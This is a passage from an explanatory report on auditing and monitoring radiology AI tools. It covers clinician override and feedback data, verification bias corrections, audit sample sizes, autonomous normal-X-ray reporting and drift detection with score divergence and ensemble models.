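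Two studies that checked disagreements between clinicians and AI against the truth show how much the share in which the clinician was wrong can vary. *Impact of AI on Breast Cancer Detection Rates in Mammography*, from Singapore, compared an AI with individual readers. The AI was right in 174 of the 319 readings (55%) where it disagreed with consultants, the most senior group, in 63% of disagreements with senior residents, and in 67% of those with junior residents. Most of the readers' errors were missed cancers.

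In contrast, *External validation of an artificial intelligence tool for fracture detection in children* looked at X-rays of children with brittle bone disease and found 86 cases in which at least five radiologists contradicted the AI. The radiologists were right in 76 of them (88%). The AI had missed a fracture in 52 of those cases and flagged a false one in the other 24. The two studies tested different products on different tasks, so they don't prove that a group is more reliable than one reader. But they show that a hospital can't assume that the clinician is right, or that its proportion of clinician errors matches another hospital's.

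### What studies of overridden alerts found

Doctors have long overridden warnings from prescribing software, which alerts them to problems such as allergies and unsafe doses. These alerts mostly follow fixed rules instead of machine learning, but researchers have reviewed the overrides to judge whether each was appropriate, which is still uncommon for clinical AI.

Nanji, Slight and colleagues (2014), in *Overrides of Medication-Related Clinical Decision Support Alerts in Outpatients*, studied 157,483 alerts, of which clinicians had overridden 53%. The researchers judged about half of the overrides in a sample appropriate, but the proportion depended heavily on the type of alert. Clinicians overrode 77% of allergy alerts and 78% of alerts recommending a change because of poor kidney function, yet the reviewers judged 92% of the allergy overrides appropriate and only 12% of the kidney ones.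 Override rates alone would not have shown that the allergy alerts were mostly unnecessary, while clinicians were ignoring kidney alerts that they usually should have followed.

Wong, Amato and colleagues (2018), in *Prospective evaluation of medication-related clinical decision support over-rides in the intensive care unit*, reviewed 2,448 overrides and judged 82% of them appropriate. They found 16.5 actual or potential harmful drug events per 100 inappropriate overrides, compared with 2.7 per 100 appropriate ones. Sicker patients might account for some of that gap, but it suggests that reviewers can identify the more dangerous overrides. The reviewers needed the patients' records to do this, because an override rate alone doesn't show which overrides were inappropriate.

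### PACS-AI's ratings and what they leave open

Kadoury and colleagues report 638 clinician ratings from the Montreal Heart Institute over 13 weeks ending on August 3, 2026. Of these, 498 (78.1%) were positive. The 140 negative ratings gave these reasons:

| Reason | Ratings | Share of negative ratings |
|---|---|---|
| Missed a clinically relevant finding | 41 | 29% |
| Disagreement over a measurement | 33 | 24% |
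| Unclear or wordy text | 24 | 17% |
| Wrong image series or wrong side of the body | 19 | 14% |
| Too slow | 14 | 10% |
| Other | 9 | 6% |

At least 38 of the negative ratings, those for unclear text and slowness, were not about wrong answers. If only missed findings, measurement disagreements and errors of series or side count against the AI, approval rises from 78.1% to 85.4%. Some of those errors may also originate outside the model. For example, the software that selects the images could cause a wrong series. The reasons for the ratings are also clinicians' own judgments, and nobody reports checking whether the 41 missed findings were real.

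A larger problem is that clinicians rated only 14.9% of the reports that the AI returned. If each rating was for a different report, the AI returned about 4,280 reports (638 ÷ 0.149), and about 3,640 went unrated. If clinicians would have rejected every unrated report, the approval rate across all reports would be 498 out of 4,280, or about 12%. If they would have approved every unrated report, leaving only the 140 known rejections, it would be about 97%.

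If clinicians rate a share *c* of reports and approve a share *r* of those they rate, the true approval rate lies between *c* × *r* and *c* × *r* + (1 − *c*). The width of this range is 1 − *c*, the share left unrated, which in Montreal is 85 percentage points. Collecting more ratings narrows the range only if it raises the share of reports rated. *Evolution of an Artificial Intelligence-Powered Application for Mammography* reports a similar approval rate of 79.2% from 33 users in Moscow, who gave 8,406 responses, 13 times the number of responses in Montreal. If those responses also covered 14.9% of results, the range would be just as wide.

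The true approval rate is very unlikely to be near either limit. Clinicians chose which reports to rate, so the 14.9% they rated are not a random sample. If they were, sampling error would put true approval between about 75% and 81%. Kadoury and colleagues warn that clinicians review flagged and discordant cases more often than cases where they agree with the AI, which biases agreement rates as estimates of accuracy. That habit alone would make the AI look worse than it is, but clinicians who found the AI useless may have stopped opening its results, which would make it look better. The Montreal installation has 25 users, about 20 of them active, so a few people's habits could shift the result. Narrowing the range requires either a random sample or assumptions about the unrated cases.

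The 78.1% also combines all the models installed in Montreal, including some that ran only in silent mode. Weekly approval rose during the 13 weeks, possibly because a model improved, clinicians rated more results from a better model, or dissatisfied clinicians rated less often. Separate figures for each model, with the number of reports returned and the number of clinicians rating them, would help distinguish these explanations.

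### What should follow a rejection

At the European Congress of Radiology (ECR) in March 2026, Sergey Morozov, an AI consultant and former radiologist-manager, described a pilot by Peter Mildenberger that aims to let radiologists reject an AI's result inside the PACS when it is clearly wrong (Carey, *ECR: What's the follow-up when radiologists reject AI findings?*). Morozov stressed that someone then has to check what the radiologists rejected.

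The amount of checking depends on how often the AI and the radiologists differ. Hugh Harvey, a radiologist who advises on AI regulation, told the session that radiologists may see discrepancies in up to 5% to 10% of their reports. Many are harmless, but he wants hospitals to collect and report them all. In the running example, the AI and the radiologists differ on 550 of 10,000 scans, or 5.5%. An expert who spent three minutes on each difference would need about 27 hours to review them all.

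Some hospitals would have fewer disagreements to check. *AI for pulmonary embolism detection shows high agreement with radiologists* (Iversen, 2026) describes a study of 32,501 scans at Northwell Health in New York, where the AI and the radiologists agreed on 97.8%. That leaves about 715 disagreements over 18 months, or about 40 a month. Agreement was lower on positive scans (93.75%) than on negative ones (98.18%), so a department short of time might start with the positive scans. *Clinical utility study confirms need for strong AI oversight* (Carey) reports that a team studying an AI for pulmonary embolism across 19 New York hospitals recommended continued expert review of its results despite high agreement.

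Harvey considers trends more important than single cases. He argued that if every radiologist in a department keeps disagreeing with the AI, the AI probably has a problem, but if only one does, the problem may be with that radiologist. This is a sensible way to decide where to look first, but it doesn't show who is right. The lone dissenter may read more difficult scans, or may be the only one still checking the AI carefully. A radiologist can also look like an outlier by chance when the number of flags is small. In the running example, radiologists who judge every flag correctly reject 53% of them on average. If each sees 30 flags, roughly one in ten would reject 20 or more.

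Comparing radiologists also requires the hospital to record who rejected what, and some people at the session feared that a recorded disagreement could be used against them. A radiologist who fears this can press "agree" or press nothing. Morozov said that a department's culture and leadership strongly affect how people feel about contradicting an opinion. A hospital could reduce the fear by telling staff in advance who can see individual responses and by using those responses for learning instead of discipline.

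Suppliers also need to hear about rejections, but Harvey doubted that a busy radiologist would search a manual for an email address to report one case. He wants suppliers to accept reports from within the radiologist's normal software, either directly or through the companies that provide the PACS or the AI platform. The same channel has to handle both minor usability complaints and events in which a patient was harmed, so the form needs a way to distinguish them.

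### A minimal feedback form

A short form could cover most of these needs:

| Field | Choices | When it appears |
|---|---|---|
| Response | Agree, disagree, cannot tell | Always |
| Main reason | False finding; missed finding; wrong place, side or measurement; correct but not relevant; duplicate or already known; too late; other | After "disagree" |
| Location | A click on the image | After a false, missed or misplaced finding |
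| Possible harm to the patient | Yes, no | After "disagree"; "yes" opens an incident report |
| Comment | Free text | Optional |
| Reviewer's verdict | AI right, clinician right, both partly right, unclear | Later, for a separate reviewer |

The form can leave out anything already in the log, such as the model version or the score. The separate verdict keeps the clinician's opinion apart from the truth about the case, and the original response should stay in the log even if the reviewer overturns it. Staff also need to know what each choice means. Kadoury and colleagues say that clinicians need training in a model's intended use and limits before their feedback is meaningful. A hospital could include a few cases with known answers in that training to get its own figure to compare with Dean's 70%.

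If agreeing takes five seconds and disagreeing takes 20, responding to all 900 flags in the running example would take a little over three hours. The hospital could also show the form for a random 5% of unflagged scans. This would add 455 scans and about 40 minutes, and the sample would include, on average, about four of the 75 bleeds that the AI missed.

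## Estimating an AI's accuracy from clinicians' decisions

In Montreal, clinicians rated only 14.9% of the AI's reports. Even if the radiologists in the running example responded to all 900 flags, their responses wouldn't directly give the AI's positive predictive value, because radiologists sometimes accept a false flag or reject a true one. Suppose they accept 30% of the 475 false flags and reject 5% of the 425 true ones. They would then accept about 142 false flags and 404 true ones, or 546 of the 900. If the hospital counted every accepted flag as correct, it would calculate a positive predictive value of 61%, when the true value is 47%.

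In general, if *v* is the true positive predictive value, *f* the share of false flags that radiologists accept, and *r* the share of true flags that they reject:

apparent value = *v* × (1 − *r*) + (1 − *v*) × *f*

These errors also make any change look smaller than it is. When the hospital starts scanning many patients with minor head injuries, the true value drops from 47% to 26%, as calculated earlier. The apparent value drops only from 61% to 47%, because each percentage point of real change moves the acceptance rate by 0.65 points (1 − *r* − *f*).

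A hospital can correct the figure by having an expert reread the scans from a random sample of accepted flags and another of rejected ones. In samples of 100 each, the expert would find bleeds on about 74 of the accepted scans and 6 of the rejected ones. Applying those rates to all 546 accepted and 354 rejected flags gives 425 true flags, or 47% of the 900.

Checking the flags, however carefully, will not reveal the bleeds the AI missed. The same 900 flags, 425 of them correct, could come from an AI that missed no bleeds (100% sensitivity) or one that missed 750 (36% sensitivity). The reverse problem occurs in pathology, where some laboratories run a confirmatory stain only on slides that first tested negative. *Translational AI in whole-slide image cancer histopathology* points out that this makes it impossible to estimate specificity or positive predictive value, because no one looks for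 false positives.

### Verification bias and its correction

To estimate sensitivity, the hospital has to check some unflagged scans. Suppose an expert establishes whether there is a bleed on each of the 900 flagged scans and on 400 of the 9,100 unflagged ones, chosen at random, and finds three missed bleeds among the 400. The AI's true sensitivity is 85% and its true specificity is 95%, but putting all 1,300 checked scans into one table gives a sensitivity of 99% (425 out of 428) and a specificity of 46% (397 out of 872).

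This is verification bias, which occurs when the cases checked for the correct diagnosis are not a representative sample of all cases. The 1,300 scans include every false flag but only a few of the missed bleeds and of the scans the AI correctly left unflagged. This bias is common because the best test for a disease is often expensive, slow or invasive, and as *Partial Verification Bias Correction Using Inverse Probability Bootstrap Sampling* notes, doctors usually reserve it for patients whose first test was positive.

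Published research has the same weakness. *Artificial intelligence in breast cancer screening*, a review of 13 studies, calls verification bias their main limitation. Only seven of the studies checked a cancer registry for women who had screened negative. The other six counted only the cancers that screening had found.

Colin Begg and Robert Greenes published the standard correction in 1983. It applies the share of bleeds among the checked unflagged scans to the unchecked ones. Weighting each checked scan by the inverse of its chance of being checked gives the same result. The expert checked every flagged scan, so each counts once. Each unflagged scan had a 400 in 9,100 chance of being checked, so each one she checked counts as 22.75 scans.

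| | Scans checked | Weight | Bleeds, weighted | No bleed, weighted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 900 | 1 | 425 | 475 |
| Not flagged | 400 | 22.75 | 3 × 22.75 ≈ 68 | 397 × 22.75 ≈ 9,032 |

The estimated sensitivity is now 425 out of 493, or 86%, and the specificity is 95%. Both are close to the truth.

The correction is valid only if, among scans with the same AI result, the chance of being checked does not depend on whether the patient has a bleed. Statisticians call this condition "missing at random", and drawing the 400 scans by lottery guarantees it.

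Using whatever checks happen to exist does not give a reliable estimate. Suppose the hospital used 400 unflagged patients who had a second scan within two days, rather than choosing patients by lottery. Doctors ordered many of those scans because the patient was getting worse, so the scans might show 20 missed bleeds instead of three. With the same weight of 22.75, the hospital would estimate 455 misses and a sensitivity of 48%, far below the true 85%.

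If the log records which patients were getting worse, the hospital can calculate separate weights for them and for the rest. The assumption then needs to hold only within each group. If a doctor ordered the scan because the patient "didn't look right" and wrote nothing down, weighting by recorded facts can't remove the bias. The hospital can only test how much the accuracy estimate changes under different guesses about the unchecked patients.

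The same condition applies to responses to flags. According to *Verification problems in diagnostic accuracy studies*, predictive values are unbiased if the decision to check a patient depends only on the test result, but biased if it also depends on other information about the patient. Radiologists may use such information when they choose which flags to respond to.

### How many unflagged scans to audit

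An estimate based on three missed bleeds is imprecise. One more would have lowered the estimated sensitivity from 86% to 82%, and one fewer would have raised it to 90%. Three misses in 400 scans give a 95% interval of about 14 to 198 misses among all 9,100. Treating the flagged cases as known, since the expert checked all of them, puts sensitivity between roughly 68% and 97%, a range too wide to distinguish a very good AI from one that misses nearly a third of bleeds.

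In *Design-Based Validation Method of EHR Algorithms to Address Partial Verification Bias*, Tang, Blasingame and colleagues (2026) explain how to plan such an audit. They studied algorithms that search electronic health records (EHRs) for patients with a particular condition, such as breast cancer that has come back, but the same arithmetic applies to scans. In their design, reviewers check every positive case and a simple random sample of the negatives, and are assumed to make no mistakes.

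If the AI's true sensitivity is 85%, their formula gives the following intervals for larger audits. The hours assume three minutes per scan.

| Unflagged scans reread | Missed bleeds found, on average | Expected 95% interval for sensitivity | Expert time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 8 | 75% to 91% | 50 hours |
| 2,000 | 16 | 79% to 90% | 100 hours |
| 4,000 | 33 | 81% to 88% | 200 hours |

To estimate sensitivity to within about five percentage points, a hospital has to reread some 2,000 unflagged scans, more than a fifth of the total. It needs this many because the precision depends mainly on how many missed bleeds the expert finds, and missed bleeds are rare. The hospital could spread the work over a year, but the result would be an average for the year, which would mean little if the AI had changed during that time.

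Using the AI's scores to choose which scans to review can reduce the number needed. Suppose 60 of the 75 missed bleeds are among the 910 unflagged scans with the highest scores, just below the threshold. Tang and colleagues use Neyman allocation, which samples more cases from groups that are large or in which the truth is hard to predict. For a sample of 400 scans, it would take 157 from the high-scoring group and 243 from the other 8,190. Each sampled scan would count 5.8 times in the first group and 33.7 times in the second. The expected interval is 73% to 92%, about as narrow as a simple random sample of 800 scans would give.

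A hospital rarely knows in advance where the misses are. Tang and colleagues therefore begin with a simple random pilot sample and switch to the targeted method only if the pilot suggests a worthwhile gain. In their simulations, targeting helped when missed cases clustered at certain scores and made little difference when the scores predicted misses poorly. The method can't be used with a product that returns only a yes or a no. Even with good scores, the hospital can't skip the low-scoring group entirely, because a bleed that the AI fails to recognise at all will have a low score.

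An audit that finds no missed bleeds also doesn't prove that the AI missed none. If the AI misses 75 bleeds, an expert who rereads 400 unflagged scans still has about a 3% chance of finding none. Tang and colleagues give an exact method for this case. By that method, as many as 81 missed bleeds would be compatible with finding none, so the 95% interval for sensitivity would be 84% to 100%.

The expert's mistakes matter more in the unflagged group, because the weights multiply them. If she wrongly sees a bleed on two of the 400 scans, the estimated number of misses rises from 68 to 114, and sensitivity falls from 86% to 79%. It's worth having a second expert confirm every apparent miss.

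When a condition is rare, almost any AI will have a high negative predictive value, which is the share of unflagged scans that really are clear. Some hospitals might prefer to report this measure because it sounds better than sensitivity. In the audit, it is 397 out of 400, or 99%, while sensitivity is 86%. *Artificial Intelligence Versus Human Interpretation in Diagnostic Radiology* cites a test on 346 chest X-rays in which an AI for collapsed lungs had a negative predictive value of 99.7%, even though it missed one of the only four patients who had a collapsed lung.

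### Reports written after seeing the AI's result

Expert time is expensive, so many hospitals use the signed report as the reference standard. Brady and colleagues accept it as a stand-in for the truth in continuous monitoring, but warn that its quality may differ from that of the labels in the original validation studies.

The report is not an independent reference if the radiologist saw the AI's result before writing it. In the running example, radiologists accept 142 false flags and report them as bleeds. Suppose they also overlook 20 of the 75 bleeds that the AI missed, because the lack of a flag reassures them. Judged against the reports, the AI would then appear to have 546 correct flags and 55 misses, for a sensitivity of 91% and a positive predictive value of 61%. The true figures are 85% and 47%. The AI's apparent accuracy rises as radiologists follow it more closely, and both figures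 would reach 100% if they copied it every time.

The commentary *Comparison of radiological interpretation made by veterinary radiologists* criticises an extreme version of this in a study of commercial AI that reads X-rays of cats and dogs. The study counted as correct whatever answer was given by the majority of a group that included the AI. The commentary calls this circular, because the AI's own answers helped determine the standard they were judged against.

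Having experts review only the disagreements doesn't solve the problem. In the example, they would review the 354 rejected flags and the 55 bleeds that only the radiologists found. They would count as correct the 21 true flags that radiologists had rejected, which would raise the AI's apparent positive predictive value from 61% to 63%, further above its true value. They would never see the 142 false flags that radiologists accepted or the 20 bleeds that both the AI and the radiologists missed, because in those cases the AI and the report agree.

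In silent mode the reports are independent of the AI, but they can still be wrong, and their errors often make the AI look worse. If unaided radiologists miss 10% of bleeds, they will fail to confirm about 42 of the AI's 425 correct flags, and its apparent positive predictive value will be 42%. An expert who adjudicates the disagreements can recognise those 42 flags as correct.

Routine radiology reports can miss many abnormalities. Diagnostic Imaging's *Autonomous AI Shows Nearly 27 Percent Higher Sensitivity than Radiology Reports* describes a Danish study in which a commercial AI identified 1,090 of 1,100 abnormal chest X-rays. For the most urgent abnormalities, the AI's sensitivity was 99.8%, compared with 93.5% for the radiologists' reports. If the researchers had treated the reports as the truth, they would have counted many of the AI's correct findings as false alarms.

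Silent mode usually ends when the AI goes live, but the hospital can still ask experts to reread scans without seeing the AI's result. *Missed and true interval cancers on digital breast tomosynthesis screening mammograms*, a Norwegian study, did this for breast cancers found between screening rounds. Three radiologists reviewed the earlier mammograms without the AI's markings or scores. Representatives of the cancer registry and the public health institute attended and recorded the data. The radiologists had also worked on the screening trial that produced the mammograms, which the study lists as a possible source of bias.

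A hospital can easily unblind the expert by accident. If she knows that the AI flagged none of the 400 scans on her list, she knows its result for every scan. Mixing in some flagged scans, in random order, prevents this. The list should also leave out the original report, which may repeat the AI's result. For difficult scans, two experts can read independently, and a third can decide when they disagree.

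Even a blinded expert who sees only the same images as the AI may miss what they don't show clearly. *Reference Standards in Artificial Intelligence Detection of Apical Periodontitis* reviewed 44 studies of dental AI and found that 33 used an expert's reading of the same image as the correct answer. In the review's words, accuracy in those studies "describes agreement with a reader". Only six studies used an independent test for disease present at the time, in most cases a three-dimensional scan to check a flat X-ray. For brain bleeds, an MRI or a repeat CT could serve as the independent test for some patients, but doctors order these scans for clinical reasons, so the hospital would need weights again. For an AI that predicts deterioration, treatment may prevent the outcome that the AI predicted.

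### The Royal College's pneumothorax audit

The Royal College of Radiologists has published an example protocol that combines several of these methods. It is for an AI that checks chest X-rays for pneumothorax (air around the lung that makes it collapse). The hospital runs the audit in shadow mode and repeats it after the AI goes live.

The simple version needs no special software. Staff collect every X-ray the AI flagged over a set period and review the image and report to decide whether each flag was right. The share of flags that were right is the positive predictive value. When a flag was right, staff also check whether emergency doctors had written down the pneumothorax before the radiology report arrived. This shows where a flag could have helped, since it adds little if the emergency doctor has already seen the problem. The simple version can't estimate sensitivity, because staff don't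 check the unflagged X-rays.

The in-depth version uses software to search all the reports, as described earlier, and an expert reviews each mismatch between the AI and the report. The hospital then calculates sensitivity, specificity and both predictive values. It also calculates the enhanced detection rate, which measures how many more cases the AI could have helped to find:

enhanced detection rate = cases that the AI flagged and the report missed / all confirmed cases

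Suppose that 100 of 5,000 X-rays taken in shadow mode show a pneumothorax:

| | Report mentions it | Report misses it |
|---|---|---|
| AI flags it | 78 | 7 |
| AI misses it | 10 | 5 |

The expert confirms the seven cases that only the AI found and the ten that only the reports mentioned. Adding the 78 cases that both identified gives 95 confirmed cases, so the enhanced detection rate is 7 out of 95, or 7.4%. Brady and colleagues instead divide by the number of reports that mention the condition, which gives 7 out of 88, or 8.0%. The difference is small here but grows if the reports miss many cases, so a hospital comparing its rate with another's needs to know which formula each used.

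The rate shows what the AI could add, but it may add less in use because a radiologist may dismiss some of the seven correct flags once she sees them. If she accepts five of them, those five will appear in her reports, and the same calculation in live use will give a much lower rate even though the AI is working as before. The protocol therefore limits this calculation to shadow mode. For the live phase, it compares how often radiologists and emergency doctors detect a pneumothorax before and after the AI's introduction.

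The audit's main weakness is that it cannot detect the five cases that both the AI and the radiologists missed. The protocol defines a true negative as an X-ray on which neither the AI nor the report identifies a pneumothorax, so all five count as correct. The AI's measured sensitivity is therefore 89% (85 out of 95) instead of 85%, and the radiologists' is 93% instead of 88%.

The hospital can infer little about this from the numbers it can see. If the AI and the radiologists missed cases for unrelated reasons, the hospital could expect about one shared miss, based on the other three cells of the table (7 × 10 ÷ 78). But a small pneumothorax hidden behind a rib is hard for both to see, so there are probably more shared misses than that.

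A random audit could easily miss the collapsed lungs that both the AI and the reports missed. If the AI also raises 100 false flags, the AI and the reports agree that 4,805 X-rays are clear, but five of these show a collapsed lung. An expert who rereads 400 of the 4,805 at random has about a two in three chance of finding none of the five. Searching later records for patients who returned with a collapsed lung would cover all 4,805, but it could miss patients who went to another hospital and include some whose lung collapsed after the X-ray.

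The Royal College allows hospitals that only want to detect change to compare agreement rates over time without establishing which findings are correct, provided that they use the same method throughout. This works reasonably well for comparing one live audit with the next. It works less well for comparing shadow mode with live use, an example given in the guidance, because radiologists' reports are independent of the AI only in shadow mode. Agreement could rise after launch simply because radiologists have started to follow the AI.

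### When AI reports normal X-rays alone

All the methods that compare the AI with a clinician's report need a clinician to write one, which is no longer certain for chest X-rays. The Lithuanian company Oxipit holds a European CE mark for software that reports normal chest X-rays on its own. In September 2026, the company Vara gained a similar certificate for normal breast-screening exams, according to *Imaging AI Tools Now Triage 14 Conditions and File Reports* (Blake, 2026). *Autonomous reporting of ‘normal’ chest X-rays by artificial intelligence* (Nash, Vaz and colleagues, 2026) explains that the United Kingdom's rules on medical radiation still require a human to sign off each report, and discusses what would have to change to allow autonomous reporting. The pressure to allow it is considerable because about 330,000 X-rays in the country have waited more than 30 days for a report.

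Developers usually set such an AI to be very cautious. Nash and colleagues cite studies in which the AI's sensitivity was above 99% but its specificity was only 28% to 67%, so it still sent between a third and nearly three quarters of normal X-rays to a radiologist. The safety question concerns the X-rays that the AI does not send to a radiologist.

In the largest British test, *AI Triage of Normal Chest Radiographs*, Storey, Chung and colleagues (2026) ran a commercial AI in silent mode on 63,083 chest X-rays at five hospital sites over a year. The AI classified 12,422 as normal. Experts reviewed the cases in which the AI and the report differed. They set aside 412 errors by the software that read the reports and found 31 clinically significant misses.

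Storey and colleagues give the miss rate as 0.05% of all the X-rays. A hospital considering letting the AI report alone should instead divide the misses by the 12,422 X-rays that no radiologist would then see, which gives 0.25%, or one in 400. This rate is a minimum because the experts reviewed only discrepancies, not the roughly 11,700 X-rays that were normal according to both the AI and the reports. If one in 400 of those contained a significant finding that both had missed, the number of misses would nearly double.

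Larger studies don't necessarily have better reference standards. In *Autonomous chest x-ray image classification, capabilities and prospects*, Vasilev, Bazhin and colleagues (2026) reviewed 11 studies and found a typical sensitivity of 97.8%. They judged five to be at high risk of bias, some because the researchers might not have used the same reference standard for every X-ray.

One of the best results in the review comes from a study of 575,549 screening X-rays in Russia, whose first author also led the review. The review reports that the AI had a sensitivity of 99.9% and no false positives. That would mean that 45% of the people screened had an abnormal X-ray, although the review elsewhere puts the usual range at 1% to 20%. Most likely, the calculation counted as abnormal every X-ray that the AI did not clear. The AI wrongly cleared 290 X-rays, so if between 1% and 20% of the total were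 abnormal, its sensitivity was between 95% and 99.7%.

Once the AI reports alone, a hospital no longer has discrepancies to review. Nash and colleagues propose that radiologists report a random selection of the X-rays the AI has called normal. They don't think incident reports will be enough, because staff report few of the problems they have with medical devices. A missed lung tumour may also take months to cause symptoms, and by then people may not connect the tumour to the X-ray.

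Suppose the AI reports 40,000 X-rays a year as normal and misses something significant on 100 of them, or one in 400. If radiologists reread a random 5%, or 2,000 X-rays, they would find about five of the misses. From those five, the hospital could estimate only that the yearly total was probably between 30 and 230. To show with 95% confidence that the miss rate is below one in 1,000, radiologists would have to reread about 3,000 X-rays and find no misses.

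Rereading a sample is also slow to reveal a sudden fault. Radiologists rereading about five or six X-rays a day would normally find one miss every ten weeks. If a fault made the AI miss four times as many, they would find one every two and a half weeks. For each miss in the sample, there would be about 19 others among the X-rays nobody had reread. In AuntMinnie's *Is AI ready for autonomous reads of chest x-rays?*, the radiologist Gefter argues that autonomous AI would need highly reliable, real-time drift detection, which he says does not exist.

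The sample works best if the X-rays go into the ordinary worklists without a label, so that radiologists don't know the AI has already called them normal. Seeing a random supply of normal X-rays might also help with another problem that Nash and colleagues raise, that radiologists who see only abnormal ones may lose their sense of what normal looks like.

Radiologists and the AI's developer also need to define "normal" the same way. Nash and colleagues found no consensus on the definition. Some studies exclude any long-standing change from "normal", while others accept minor findings that need no treatment. If the developer used the looser definition and the radiologists use the stricter one, the audit will count harmless old scars as misses.

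The radiologists should also see why the doctor requested the X-ray. Nash and colleagues give the example of a lifelong smoker with a cough and weight loss, who may need a CT scan even if the X-ray is normal. A radiologist who audited only the image would mark the AI's report as correct, but one who knew the patient's history might have recommended the scan.

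## Detecting a change in the AI's performance

Rereading a random sample of cases is slow to reveal a sudden fault, so hospitals can also watch faster signals. Some of these need no labels, so they can be tracked without knowing the correct answer for each case. Others need a label from either a reference standard or the clinician's conclusion. The clinician's conclusion arrives sooner but is sometimes wrong.

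| Signal | What the hospital needs | When it is available |
|---|---|---|
| Inputs, such as patients' ages or image contrast | The data sent to the AI | At once |
| Output scores and flag rate | The log | At once |
| Agreement with other models | Other models that do the same task | Within minutes |
| Disagreement rate | The clinician's conclusion | When the clinician signs the report |
| Sensitivity | The truth about flagged and unflagged cases | Weeks to years later |
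| Calibration, the match between predicted and actual risk | Scores and outcomes | After the period the AI predicts |

There is little research on how to use these signals. In *Monitoring performance of clinical artificial intelligence in health care*, Andersen, Birk-Korch and colleagues (2024) found 39 sources that described a specific monitoring method. Of these, 21 covered only direct measures of performance, five covered only indirect signs of a possible change, and 11 covered both. Only nine reported that anyone had tested or used the method in a clinic.

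### Measuring a shift in the AI's scores

Suppose a scanner upgrade changes the scores of the AI that flags brain bleeds, which flags any scan scoring 0.50 or more:

| Score | Baseline | After the upgrade |
|---|---|---|
| 0 to 0.25 | 80% | 60% |
| 0.25 to 0.50 | 11% | 27% |
| 0.50 to 0.75 | 4% | 8% |
| 0.75 to 1 | 5% | 5% |

The flag rate rises from 9% to 13%, but most of the change is below the threshold, where no radiologist would notice it. Jensen-Shannon divergence turns the whole change into one number. Let *pᵢ* be the share of scores in band *i* at baseline, *qᵢ* the share now, and *mᵢ* the average of the two. Then:

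divergence = ½ Σ *pᵢ* log₂(*pᵢ* / *mᵢ*) + ½ Σ *qᵢ* log₂(*qᵢ* / *mᵢ*)

Each sum is a Kullback-Leibler divergence, an older measure of how far one distribution departs from another. Comparing each period with the average of the two keeps the result between 0 (identical distributions) and 1 (no overlap). For the data in the table, the result is 0.040. If the hospital knew only whether the AI had flagged each scan, the result for the same upgrade would be 0.003.

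To interpret these numbers, the hospital needs to know what an ordinary week looks like. With 200 scans a week in four bands, chance alone produces a divergence of about 0.003, so 0.040 would stand out. But suppose the 200 scans come from five equally busy scanners and only one has the upgrade. The divergence for the whole hospital would then be about 0.002, too small to distinguish from chance. For the upgraded scanner alone, it would still be around 0.040, compared with about 0.014 expected by chance for 40 scans.

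*New Epochs in AI Supervision* (Venugopal, Gupta and colleagues, 2023) proposed both kinds of divergence as early warnings for radiology AI. A 2026 *RadioGraphics* article by Venugopal and colleagues gives an example that follows one scanner week by week. A software update in week 6 pushed the Jensen-Shannon divergence over the alarm threshold in week 7. In week 8 the team looked for the cause, rolled back part of the change, and paused the AI while they fixed errors in preprocessing, the step that prepares images for the AI. The team switched the AI back on after retesting, and the divergence returned to normal in week 10.

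The AI therefore processed altered images for at least a week before anyone acted. In week 10, the scores again resembled those from before the update, but confirming that they were as accurate would require labels.

### The mammography upgrade

A flag rate alone can reveal a large fault. The mammography upgrade mentioned earlier took place at a Scottish screening service, where researchers ran a commercial AI on stored mammograms from 55,916 screening visits over three years. The AI stayed the same throughout, but four of the five mammography machines received new software, on different dates. After each upgrade, the AI's monthly recall rate on that machine rose from 8–13% to 24–39%.

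The staggered dates make it unlikely that a change in the women attending caused the jump. The human readers provide a further check, because the first reader's monthly recall rate stayed between about 3% and 8% throughout. This suggests that the upgrade did not affect how people read the images.

At the supplier's preset threshold, the AI would have recalled 47.7% of women over the whole three years. The Royal College of Radiologists mistakenly gives this figure, as nearly 50%, for the recall rate after the upgrade. The tripling appeared only after the supplier had calculated a new threshold for the site.

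The supplier then set one threshold for the old software (0.27) and another for the new (0.43). On mammograms that the supplier had not used to set the thresholds, the AI had a recall rate of 13.0% and flagged 277 of the 303 cancers that screening had found. Anyone watching the recall rate could have noticed the fault without knowing any woman's diagnosis, but setting new thresholds required mammograms from women whose diagnosis was known. So few cancers had occurred since the upgrade that the researchers had to send the supplier 35 more cancer cases.

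Google's mammography AI had a similar problem, according to the 2026 study *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening*. Researchers first tested the AI on 115,973 stored mammograms from five British screening services. When they ran it on live cases at 12 sites, without affecting care, they found a shift in the data and had to recalibrate the threshold.

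### Checking the AI against other models

A hospital can also run other models on the same scans and compare their results with the AI's. Fang, Johnston and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Real-time Assessment of Intracranial Hemorrhage Detection AI*, built a system at Stanford that does this, called an ensembled monitoring model. They trained five neural networks of different designs on a public set of 18,370 head scans. Each network independently classifies a scan as showing a bleed or not, and the share of the five that agree with the AI indicates how far to trust its result. The system needs only the AI's yes or no, so it works with commercial products that don't show their scores.

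The team tested it on 2,919 scans, using an FDA-cleared product as the AI to monitor:

| | AI right | AI wrong | Share wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| All five networks agree with the AI | 1,479 | 138 | 9% |
| At least one network disagrees | 848 | 454 | 35% |

The AI was about four times as likely to be wrong when a network disagreed with it. However, all five networks agreed with the AI on 138 of its 592 errors (23%). The detailed counts imply that 117 of these were missed bleeds. Fang and colleagues found that the shared errors mostly involved very faint bleeds or features that look like blood, and they warn that full agreement could give clinicians false confidence in such cases.

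The system's value also depends on how common bleeds are. When the AI doesn't flag a scan, the system warns the radiologist only if all five networks detect a bleed. At a prevalence of 30%, these warnings raised accuracy by 3.4% in relative terms, with a false-alarm rate of 1.1%. At 5%, as in the running example, the gain was 0.41% and the false-alarm rate 1.4%. Both gains assume that radiologists correct every error they are warned about. In a later policy brief, *Operationalizing Real-Time Monitoring of Clinical AI*, Fang, Cheuy and colleagues (2026) accept that false alarms often outweigh the benefit of warnings on unflagged scans when bleeds are rare. They also report that the system worked less evenly across sexes, ages and racial groups than they would like.

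These results concern single scans. The Stanford team suggests that a hospital could also track agreement over weeks or months to detect drift, but it has not tested this. In its data, all five networks agreed with the AI on 55% of scans. If that share dropped to 45% after a scanner upgrade, something would have changed, but the networks might have become worse rather than the AI. If the upgrade caused all six models to make the same errors, agreement would stay high. Carey reports in *Model monitors radiology AI tools for potential failures* that the same laboratory has also trained a model on its own CT scans and reports to flag bleeds that a commercial AI missed.

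### Why a shift is not the same as lost accuracy

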